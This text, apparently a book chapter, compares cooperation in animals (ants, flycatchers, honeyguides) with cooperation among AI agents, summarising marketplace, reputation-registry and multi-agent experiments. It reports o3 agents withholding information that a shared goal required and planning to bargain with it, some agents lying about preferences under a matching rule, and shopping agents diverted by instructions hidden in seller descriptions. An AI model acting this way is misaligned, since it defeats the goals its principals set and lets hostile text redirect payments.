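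The stronger side may be able to take away the weaker side's freedom to choose partners. Ants protect aphids and related insects in return for the sugary liquid they excrete, and some ants carry these insects between the nest and the plants the insects feed on. Ants may also suppress the growth of the wings the insects need to disperse. This keeps the supply of sugar close to the nest and strengthens the ants' position. In an experiment published in 1954, ants given a better source of sugar stopped tending their insects and began to eat them.

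## Partner choice and reputation among AI agents

AI agents can often change partners within seconds. This encourages cooperation only if cooperators get better partners than defectors do. For agents built on language models, that depends on how well they compare offers and what they can find out about strangers.

### Programs that learn whom to keep

The idea of using partner choice to make learning programs cooperate goes back to *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2020). Its agents learned by trial and error, and with random partners they quickly learned to defect. When they could choose partners, they went through several phases in which different strategies dominated, and after about 15,000 episodes they mostly cooperated.

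*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) explains mathematically why this happens. It studies policy-gradient learners, programs that gradually do more of whatever has earned them higher rewards. Each agent in the model has a single trait, its probability of cooperating, which is the same for every partner. It cannot respond to what a partner did, so any cooperation must come from who plays with whom, not from reciprocity.

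Suppose Ann is one of these agents, and that half of the others always cooperate and half always defect. She keeps her partner if both cooperate and otherwise gets a new one at random. Cooperating in the first round lowers her payoff in that round by 1, but it makes her next partner more likely to cooperate. If she defects, she gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. If she cooperates, she has a 1/2 chance of keeping a cooperator and a 1/2 chance of drawing someone new, so her next partner cooperates with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

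Now suppose that every agent cooperates at random half the time. If Ann keeps a partner who has just cooperated, that partner is no more likely than a stranger to cooperate again, so she has given up 1 and gained nothing.

In general, cooperating raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities, a measure of how much the agents differ. The variance is zero if all agents are alike and at most 1/4, as in the half-and-half population. If cooperating costs c and a partner's cooperation is worth b, agents that play two rounds before adjusting their behaviour learn to cooperate more when

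b × variance > 2c.

The cost c counts twice because an agent incurs it in both rounds, though only its first choice can get it a better partner later. Since the variance cannot exceed 1/4, b must be more than eight times c for agents to learn to cooperate this way. For Ann and Ben, b is only twice c, so they would not learn to cooperate through partner choice over two rounds.

More rounds make the condition easier to meet, because a good partner remains useful. Suppose Ann always cooperates and has found a reliable partner in the half-and-half population. If she defects once, she gains 1 but must look for a replacement. She can expect to lose 1 in the next round, 0.5 in the one after, then 0.25, and so on, which adds up to almost 2 if the series is long. Russell and colleagues proved that if cooperation is worthwhile over two rounds, it is also worthwhile over any longer series.

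They also proved that if agents always keep their partners or always change them, the population ends up defecting, whatever mix it starts from. Always keeping a partner fails because these agents cannot retaliate. The opposite of Ann's rule, keeping a partner only if both defected, does as well as hers over two rounds. It keeps defectors paired with one another, so, as under Ann's rule, they end up with worse partners than cooperators do. In later experiments that Russell and colleagues cite, agents that had to learn when to leave a partner learned to leave defectors.

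Partner choice did not make every agent cooperate in this model. As agents become more alike, keeping a good partner matters less and the reward for cooperating shrinks. When Russell and colleagues allowed for chance in what agents experience, the population split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one. Their simulations also favored cooperation by setting its benefit, b, at 30 times its cost, c.

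The differences between agents that are needed for cooperation can arise by chance. When all the agents started out cooperating half the time, those that adjusted their behaviour in large steps drifted apart by luck, and a cooperative cluster could then form. Agents that learned in small steps stayed too similar for this to happen.

### Markets that run on one model

This condition could be a problem for real markets, because nearly all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on three families of models. If thousands of agents run on the same model with similar instructions, an agent that leaves a bad partner will probably find another much like it. Random variation in a model's output does not help, just as it did not help Ann to keep a partner who cooperated by chance.

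Nor does it help if the shared model is cooperative, because a defector that loses its partner then finds an equally helpful one.

Partner choice requires lasting differences between partners, which can come from the firms behind the agents. Two firms may use the same model but differ in whether they pay their bills on time. A market that runs on one model can therefore still reward good partners if agents choose between firms. The mathematics also describes agents that learn only from their own payoffs, whereas a firm can work out in advance that cheating will drive away good customers.

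### Taking the first offer

An agent can leave a bad partner once it notices that a deal went badly, but to pick the best of several offers it has to wait for them and compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. A purchase was worth something to the customer only if it included everything they had asked for.

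Every model favoured the first offer it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time under some conditions. GPT-4.1 came closest to an even choice when hiring contractors, but still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Suppose customers' agents choose among the gardeners from the last section as GPT-4.1 did, regardless of the quality of their work. A job pays 6, and a careless gardener who spends 1 on effort nets 5. If he always replies third, he can expect 0.67 per customer (5 × 13.3%). Spending 2 more on careful work lowers this to 0.40, while spending the 2 on software that replies first raises it to 1.80. Competition therefore pushes these gardeners to reply faster, but not to improve what they offer as sellers in a biological market would.

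The models handled lists much better. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. They can evidently consider several options at once, so they seem to go wrong by accepting a tolerable offer before the next one arrives.

More choice also made customers worse off. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents approached more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

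These models are now old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, still found a strong bias towards the first option. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and showed them each choice in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel on the list 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves. But the models saw all the hotels at once, so this does not show that newer models would wait for a second offer.

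Even agents that compare offers carefully may not choose what their principals would. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed in how much more they would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale. On a $250 room, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest in the family, $500 more. Sellers have a reason to offer what popular models tend to choose, so a firm that cares about price or reliability should tell its agent that.

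The preference for early offers looks easier to fix. A platform could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together, or a firm could require its agent to get three offers before paying. Since the better models treat the offers in a list fairly evenly, either rule should remove much of the advantage of speed.

### Formal matching procedures

A platform can go further and arrange the matches itself. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with several procedures for arranging matches. Each market had five agents on each side, such as five job seekers and five companies, and the agents ran on either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

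The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance. Each job seeker submits a ranking of the companies, and the procedure applies to the first choice on each list. A company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, whose applications go to their next choices. If a company later receives an applicant it prefers, it drops the one it was holding, so applying early gives no advantage. This continues until there are no more applications to make.

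If everyone reports their true preferences, the result is stable, meaning no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Job seekers can never do better by lying about their preferences.

Free choice of partners can work well, but much less dependably than deferred acceptance, which produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When job seekers could choose whom to talk to, the figure was mostly below 70%, though it reached 99 or 100% in three settings. When agents negotiated freely with partners assigned at random, it was never above 60%.

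Agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance, reporting their true preferences about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% in a similar human experiment. But they often lied under a procedure in which a company's first acceptance is final, where lying can be advantageous, and they usually did at least as well as if everyone had been honest.

These markets left out the hardest part of choosing a partner. The researchers gave each agent its preferences and told it everyone else's, but a purchasing agent has to find out which sellers are reliable before it can rank them. Even in a stable match, a seller can take the money and send nothing. Agents therefore need to know how possible partners have behaved, and much of that information has to come from others.

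### Gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can supply this information themselves. In each round of their game, one agent could give up something to help another. No two agents met twice, so nobody could repay a favour directly, and only indirect reciprocity could sustain cooperation. In one version, the recipient then posted a public message about the other agent's behaviour, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism.

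Defecting is the only equilibrium without these messages, but with them cooperation can also be an equilibrium if agents give enough weight to the future. The threshold is again c/b. The table shows how often each model cooperated when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
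| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

When the last round was known in advance, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Their cooperation depended on a good reputation being useful later.

Zhu and colleagues also tested false reports by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused the rest of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they checked reports against their own experience and stopped helping the liars. Two liars are easy to outnumber, but a cheat on an open network may control hundreds of accounts.

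Agents in this game could refuse to help but could not pick their partners, so the results concern indirect reciprocity more than partner choice. The same messages would be just as useful for deciding whom to approach. Their form seems to matter. Tewolde and colleagues got weaker results when they showed agents a partner's past moves, though in different games. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with ones and zeros, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then.

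An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had suggested that the effect of reputation varies by model. Agents played a similar giving game over ten generations. The more successful half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

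Later researchers have found weaknesses in that design. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a known end, so self-interested agents had no good reason to cooperate. They also object that agents had access to a central record, which an open market may lack. Pilgrim and colleagues raise the possibility, which Vallinder and Hughes had acknowledged, that a model tends to make strategies more cooperative when it rewrites them. Cooperation would then increase even if it earned the agents nothing.

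Pilgrim and colleagues looked for this effect in their own experiment, in which agents answered arithmetic questions. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the agents' instructions and chose at random which versions to copy. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the increase could be chance, but it shows why such experiments need a comparison group without selection.

### Trusting a familiar name

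Models also pick up preferences among well-known names during training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same content but different named sources, and asked which was better. The models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain news outlets, scientific journals and online shops.

Some of these preferences are sensible. In one comparison, the electronics chain Best Buy was favoured 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. Others are harder to defend. When the researchers swapped the names on real news stories, the models' choices largely followed the names, and telling the models not to be biased made little difference.

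Most of the models were small and are now dated, and the study concerned publishers and shops, not other agents. If the same thing happens when agents choose partners, a famous firm could offer worse service without losing much business, while an honest newcomer would struggle to get a first order. Khan and colleagues also warn that a cheat could imitate a trusted name, because models respond similarly to names that look alike.

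Instructions worked better with unknown sellers, about whom a model has less information. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price.

A seller can also invent credentials. Bansal and colleagues had restaurants falsely advertise awards and thousands of satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to the businesses that lied. These models were also vulnerable to instructions hidden in a business's description, which often diverted all their payments to that business.

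### Registries and ratings

Public ratings are supposed to replace such claims with evidence from past customers. The most developed open scheme for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for keeping records on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all its records up to 13 May.

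The standard defines three registries:

- Identity: each agent gets a permanent number and a link to a file that lists its services and how to reach them.
- Reputation: customers post a score, with labels for what it measures, such as uptime. They can link to evidence, such as proof of payment, but don't have to.
- Validation: independent checkers record whether an agent did its work properly. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed use of this registry.

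The first two grew quickly, to more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings, but most of the entries are of little use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a working service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Typical cost of faking a reputation** | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |
| **Reviewers who appear to be coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
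| **Rated agents left with no ratings if those reviewers are removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open a second account and rate from there. A rival can post bad ratings just as easily. *AgentValve* (2026) flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests that one person controls the accounts but does not prove it, because different people's accounts can be funded from the same place.

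A few fake ratings can raise an agent's average score a lot when most agents have hardly any real ones. *AgentValve* considers a buyer that deals only with agents whose average score is at least 90. On all three blockchains, one perfect score would lift the median rated agent above that threshold. Agents can also escape a bad record by registering again, which Friedman and Resnick described as the problem of "cheap pseudonyms". They may also be able to buy a good record, since ERC-8004 lets owners transfer an agent's identity and the ratings are attached to that identity.

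Honest ratings can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. One reviewer may rate uptime and another the share of tasks completed, so the average of their ratings means little. If buyers choose by uptime alone, sellers have no reason to maintain anything else. In another of Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, agents had to pay for every token (unit of text) they produced, and altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The survivors wrote shorter answers, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though nothing in the market rewarded mistakes.

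If a platform accepts ratings only with proof of payment, the fee on each sale is what deters fake ones, because a cheat can buy from itself through a second account and get the rest of the money back. If the platform takes 5%, ten fake sales of $100 cost the cheat $50. That makes small frauds unprofitable, but it won't deter a seller that plans to disappear with the payment for a $10,000 order.

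*AgentValve* points out that a rating alone doesn't limit how much a buyer may lose. A firm can set that limit by placing small orders with strangers and larger ones as its own record of a seller grows. Strangers cannot fake that record, and the firm needs no other information to stop buying from a seller that has cheated it. But honest newcomers will also get only small orders at first, and a firm that buys a product once a year will learn too slowly for this to help much.

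## Mutualism among animals

Reciprocity and partner choice both have to prevent a party that withholds help from doing better than one that gives it. Mutualism avoids this problem because withholding help makes the party that withholds it worse off, but it applies only to help that benefits the helper.

### How one payoff changes the game

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between two households on a snowy lane, digging lowers a household's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If a household gains an extra 1.5 only when both dig, perhaps because the fuel lorry can then reach them, the game becomes a stag hunt. If it gains the extra 1.5 from clearing its own stretch, whatever the neighbours do, digging is always the better choice.

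| What you get if | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Digging always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both households dig** | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Only you dig** | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Only the neighbours dig** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Nobody digs** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. It differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma here in a single number. Your best choice is to do what the neighbours do. If they dig, you get 3.5 by digging and 3 by staying in, but if they stay in, you get nothing by digging and 1 by staying in. The stag hunt and the game in the last column both allow mutualism, since nobody has to repay anyone, but you can ignore what the neighbours will do only in the last column's game.

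In the stag hunt, a household's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to dig. If it puts that probability at q, it can expect 3.5q from digging and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from staying in. Digging is better only if q is above two thirds. Two households that each give the other an even chance of digging will therefore both stay in and get 1 each, although they would each get 3.5 if both dug.

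Confidence that the others will join is harder to achieve when many have to take part. Connor (1995), in *The benefits of mutualism*, mentions five killer whales that swam in tight formation towards a seal on an ice floe and made a wave that washed it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a whale that joins gets 3 if all five take part and nothing otherwise, while a whale that hunts alone always gets 2. A whale should then join only if it is more than two thirds sure that the other four all will. Even if each of them is independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or just under 66%, so the whale does better to hunt alone.

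### By-products, investments and larger groups

Connor classifies mutualisms by how benefits pass from one party to another. The simplest kind is a by-product benefit, where one animal helps another by doing what it would do anyway for itself. Cormorants, for example, catch food more effectively when they drive fish together, though each bird is fishing for itself.

Even an exchange can be mutualistic. Hermit crabs live in empty shells and sometimes swap them, most often when both crabs will get a better fit. One has to climb out first, which exposes it to predators for a second or two. Each crab swaps because it wants the other's shell, not to do the other a favour.

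Connor described pseudo-reciprocity in 1986. If the help costs the helper c, and raises by Δp the chance of a self-interested action by the recipient that is worth v to the helper, it pays when

v × Δp > c.

If the giver loses 1 unit by doing a favour and would gain 5 from the action it may prompt, the favour must therefore raise the chance of that action by more than 20 percentage points to benefit the giver on average. This condition doesn't include the continuation probability, because the recipient acts for its own benefit and not to secure another favour.

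The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to wild bees by calling and flying ahead of them. The people open the nest for honey, and the bird eats the pieces of comb they leave behind. Connor cites a 1989 study of honeyguides and the Boran people of Kenya, which found that the birds could get into 96% of the nests only after people had opened them. Following a bird cut people's search time by at least 64%. The bird doesn't need to keep track of which people owe it food, as long as people want honey and leave some comb.

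Other cases are less clear. Cliff swallows call when they find a swarm of insects, and the birds that arrive may help the caller track it while they feed. Connor treats the call as an investment in others, while some biologists class such calls as by-products. In ten playback trials, *Foraging intention affects whether willow tits call* found that willow tits' calls attracted more birds than background noise did and kept them feeding nearby for longer.

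 The willow tit experiment shows that calling brings company, but not that the caller gains from it.

An animal that survives or breeds better in a larger group can also gain by recruiting members, for instance by feeding another pair's chicks. Biologists call this group augmentation. They disputed whether such helping could be stable, so Kokko, Johnstone and Clutton-Brock modelled it in *The evolution of cooperative breeding through group augmentation*.

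One difficulty is that a recruit benefits the whole group, including members that did nothing to raise it. Suppose a helper loses 1 unit by feeding a chick. If the grown chick is worth 1.2 units to each member, the helper is better off even if nobody else helps. If it is worth only 0.4 units to each of five members, the group gains 2 units from the helper's loss of 1, but each member would rather leave the feeding to the others. Group augmentation is then a social dilemma, and something else has to sustain the help.

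Chestnut-crowned babblers breed in groups with helpers. *Interplay of cooperative breeding and predation risk on egg allocation and reproductive output* reports that birds of prey are less likely to attack larger groups, and that each member of a larger group runs less risk. This shows a benefit of group size, but not that babblers help in order to get it. Earl and colleagues describe a proposal that green woodhoopoe helpers compete to feed nestlings because the young birds may later leave with them and help raise the helpers' own offspring. Later researchers have questioned whether reciprocity plays a part in this.

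### The dispute over mobbing flycatchers

Mobbing is hard to classify because a bird that helps drive off an owl may benefit directly. *Mobbing behaviour in birds* (Krama, 2007) describes two experiments on pied flycatchers in Latvia. Krams and colleagues published the second in 2008.

The first used pairs of nests 34 to 47 metres apart. The researchers put a stuffed owl by one nest for 15 minutes. At 17 sites, they had caught the neighbours beforehand and played recorded alarm calls to make them seem at home but unwilling to help. An hour later, the owl appeared at the neighbours' own nest, and only four of these 17 pairs got help. At another 17 sites, the neighbours were free to help, and all of them did. They all got help in return.

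The second experiment used three nests about 50 metres apart. When pair A first faced an owl, pair B was captive and pair C came to help. An hour later, A nearly always went to C's nest rather than B's. A stayed away from B's nest even when only B had an owl, although C usually joined B.

In 2009 the biologists Andrew Russell and Jonathan Wright replied that immediate self-interest could explain each step:

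- C helped A because an owl hunts over a much larger area than a flycatcher's territory, so an owl near A's nest also threatens C's.
- A went to C because mobbing in company is safer and more effective, and A had learned that C joins in.
- A avoided B because it expected to face the owl alone. C had no bad experience of B, so it came.

On this view, A's help still depends on what its neighbours did before, but A helps them because their behaviour suggests they will be useful allies, not because it owes them anything.

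The third step is the weakest. *The use of the terms "reciprocity" and "reciprocal altruism" in biology* (2012) points out that B was already mobbing the owl at its own nest and that A could see this. Krams and David Wheatcroft made the same point. A therefore had little reason to expect to be alone, though it might still have expected B to give up sooner than C.

Krama, Vrublevska and colleagues (2012), in *You mob my owl, I'll mob yours*, tried to separate the explanations by varying the distance between nests. Close neighbours always helped, while distant ones helped only those that had helped them. The result counts against the first step, because at the longer distance the threat from the owl was not enough to bring the birds out. It is weaker evidence against the other two, since a bird with less at stake might also be choosier about its allies. The finding that flycatchers help a neighbour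 that was absent, but not one that seemed to refuse, is ambiguous in the same way, because an absent neighbour has given no sign of being a poor ally.

In all these experiments, the neighbour that had earned help was also the more promising ally. A better test would separate these two reasons for helping by using nests far enough apart that the owl threatens only one.

| The neighbour | If birds repay help | If birds look for useful allies |
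|---|---|---|
| **Refused before, but now has many birds mobbing with it** | They stay away | They join |
| **Helped before, but now barely mobs the owl** | They join | They stay away |

It would also help to know how much a bird risks by joining a mob. Krama argues that mobbing has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and has shown that it can be dangerous. When the researchers played mobbing calls from nest boxes baited with a quail egg, predators raided 13 of the boxes with calls and only one of the silent boxes beside them. In a comparison of long and short calling, 22 of the 23 raided boxes had played the long calls. But the predators went to the nest the calls came from, and a bird that mobs at its neighbour's nest may mainly endanger the neighbour's chicks. The experiments therefore don't measure the helper's own loss.

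Mutualism is enough to explain mobbing between nests 20 metres apart. Reciprocity remains the better explanation for distant nests, because it accounts for A's refusal to join a mob that had already formed.

### When mutualism lasts

Those close neighbours also show that mutualism doesn't require animals to remember or punish a refusal, since they helped whatever the other pair had done before. Mistakes do less damage too. If helping always benefits the helper, a neighbour that fails to help once gives the others no reason to stop, so it doesn't start the kind of feud that traps two tit-for-tat players.

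The arrangement is only as stable as the interests behind it, and the example of one nest parasite is enough to show this.

Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, including oropendolas. Connor cites a 1968 study in which cowbird chicks ate botfly larvae that would otherwise have harmed the oropendola chicks, so the hosts gained by accepting the eggs. Where oropendolas nested beside certain wasps or bees, botflies were scarce and the hosts rejected cowbird eggs.

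Partners' interests can also overlap only partly. A flower gains when an insect picks up pollen while drinking its nectar, but an insect with a longer tongue can drink without touching the pollen. Deeper flowers then do better, which favours even longer tongues. Connor reports experimental support for Darwin's idea that this kind of race produced some very deep flowers.

Mutualism also doesn't produce help when the helper would lose more than it gains. If a household's own gain from digging is only 0.8, it will stay indoors, even though digging would leave the two households 1.8 better off in total. Getting that help requires reciprocity, payment or some other incentive.

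Animals may fail to act together even when all would gain, because none can count on the others. Krama describes an experiment in which chaffinches found a stuffed owl near their nests early in the breeding season. Chaffinches living among birds that had stayed all winter mobbed it vigorously, while those among newly arrived migrants responded weakly or not at all. A week later, the latter group mobbed more strongly.

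Krama attributes the change to reciprocity, which becomes possible once neighbours recognise one another. A stag hunt would also explain it, because attacking an owl alone is dangerous and a chaffinch needs to be fairly sure that others will follow. Whenever chaffinches mobbed, both early in the season and later, more than half of nearby songbirds joined them, so some of the silent chaffinches could probably have got help by calling.

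## Shared interest among AI agents

Two flycatchers share an interest in driving off an owl only if it threatens both their nests. AI agents can share an interest by design, because a firm can give the same goal to all the agents it runs. Agents run by different firms are more like the flycatchers, since their goals coincide only as far as the firms' circumstances do.

### How much the goals must overlap

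Suppose Ann and Ben are agents of one firm, which wants the highest total score, so each counts both players' points instead of only its own. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the total is 4 if both help, 3 if one helps and 2 if neither does. Helping raises the total by 1 whatever the other agent does, so there is no longer a dilemma.

Agents of different principals usually fall somewhere between this case and pure self-interest. Let w be the weight that an agent's goal gives to the other party's gain, from 0 if it ignores that gain to 1 if it counts it as fully as its own. If helping costs c and gives the other party b, the agent should help when

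w × b > c, or w > c/b.

This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness. For example, suppose one haulage firm owns 30% of another. If a favour costs the first firm 1 and gives the second 2, the first gets back only 0.6, so its agent should refuse. If the same favour gave the second firm 10, the first would get back 3, and its agent should help even if it expects no repayment.

When an agent loses nothing by helping, any positive weight on a shared goal is enough reason to help. For example, an agent that sends a colleague a copy of a document still has the document. If a shared goal doesn't produce cooperation in such cases, it is unlikely to do so when helping means giving up a lot.

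### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this case with groups of ten copies of one model. They divided 100 pieces of information among the agents and kept each agent supplied with two tasks that needed four pieces each. An agent could look up who held a piece and ask for a copy. They instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Only the agent that submitted a task earned the $10,000 for it, so sending information did not affect the sender's own revenue.

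The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of that, while groups of the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across eight models, general ability did not predict how well a group did.

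A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to share, or that they were bad at asking for information and submitting tasks. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows scores for six of the models as a percentage of the simple program's score.

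| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Groups of o3 agents did very well once they no longer depended on one another to send information, so they evidently understood the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had the opposite problem, sharing information readily but doing poorly at asking for it and submitting.

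Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but its results fit that description less well. When its agents made their own requests, they answered 95% of the requests they received. Their output fell only when software began asking every holder for every missing piece in every round. They may have struggled with the number of requests rather than become less willing to help.

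o3's private notes strengthen the case against it. About 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may not reveal what drove the agents' choices, but they suggest that o3 treated a common task as a series of trades. Making help conditional protects an agent from exploitation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but these agents faced no such risk, so waiting for the other side to go first only delayed everyone.

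The researchers then tried three remedies. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent raised o3's output from 17% to 49% of the program's. The payment turned costless help into mutualism, since the sender now gained too. Spelling out the best policy in three steps raised o3's output only to 31%, but it doubled GPT-5-mini's, possibly because the general instruction to cooperate had not made clear what to do.

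Hiding the agents' revenues from one another, along with some other information, more than doubled GPT-4.1 Mini's very low output but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. An agent that wants to beat the others has a reason not to help them even if helping takes nothing from it, and hiding revenues can remove that reason. But agents that already cooperate may use the same information to see how the group is doing.

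### Groups of agents with one goal

These models date from 2025, and newer ones can work well in groups if the job suits them. Anthropic had 45 Claude agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and gave them a forum for coordinating. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

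The separate agents had to look in the main directories, but about half of the group's finds were outside them. Without those finds, the two methods were about equally efficient. But both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and agents in the group had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The job suited a group partly because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

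Agents did worse when they had to build on one another's code. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to make an online fantasy game. The 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

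Agents with the same goal can also fail to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. No agent gained by withholding facts, so these groups failed because of poor communication and judgement, not conflicting interests.

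Extra agents are not always worth having. *TeamBench* (2026), which gave each team member a separate role, found that teams rarely outperformed a single agent on average across 13 models.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started working on the game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Acting alike helps in a stag hunt, where everyone has to join in, but not when a group needs its members to try different things or catch one another's mistakes.

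### When each user has a separate agent

A firm can tell its own agents what to prioritize, but agents that serve different people may have no common instructions, even if everyone would gain from a compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much a group loses in this situation. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

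The users had their own goals but drew on the same resource. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers needed their code merged before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible value.

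| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| **Code release** | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| **Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked** | 84% | 71% | Firmer instructions about booking |
| **Joint order: one user's special request met** | About twice as often as separate agents | – | Making an agent read its messages before it orders |

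The coordinator had the advantages of serving the whole group and having everyone's requests in one place. The remedies suggest that much of the gap came from poor communication and follow-through rather than conflicting goals, because none of them changed whom the users' own agents worked for.

The joint orders show this most clearly. Someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% met the request, compared with 46% when they reran the orders unchanged. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely helped.

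In the clinic, many agents postponed an urgent patient to a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions that forbade this and told agents to act on information from a patient's relatives raised the success rate with Opus 5 to 95%, higher than a coordinator achieved without them. Opus 5 agents also did better when they could not message one another and relied on the clinic's shared notes.

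Teams managed the computing budget worse because no one was in charge. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, these teams outperformed the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

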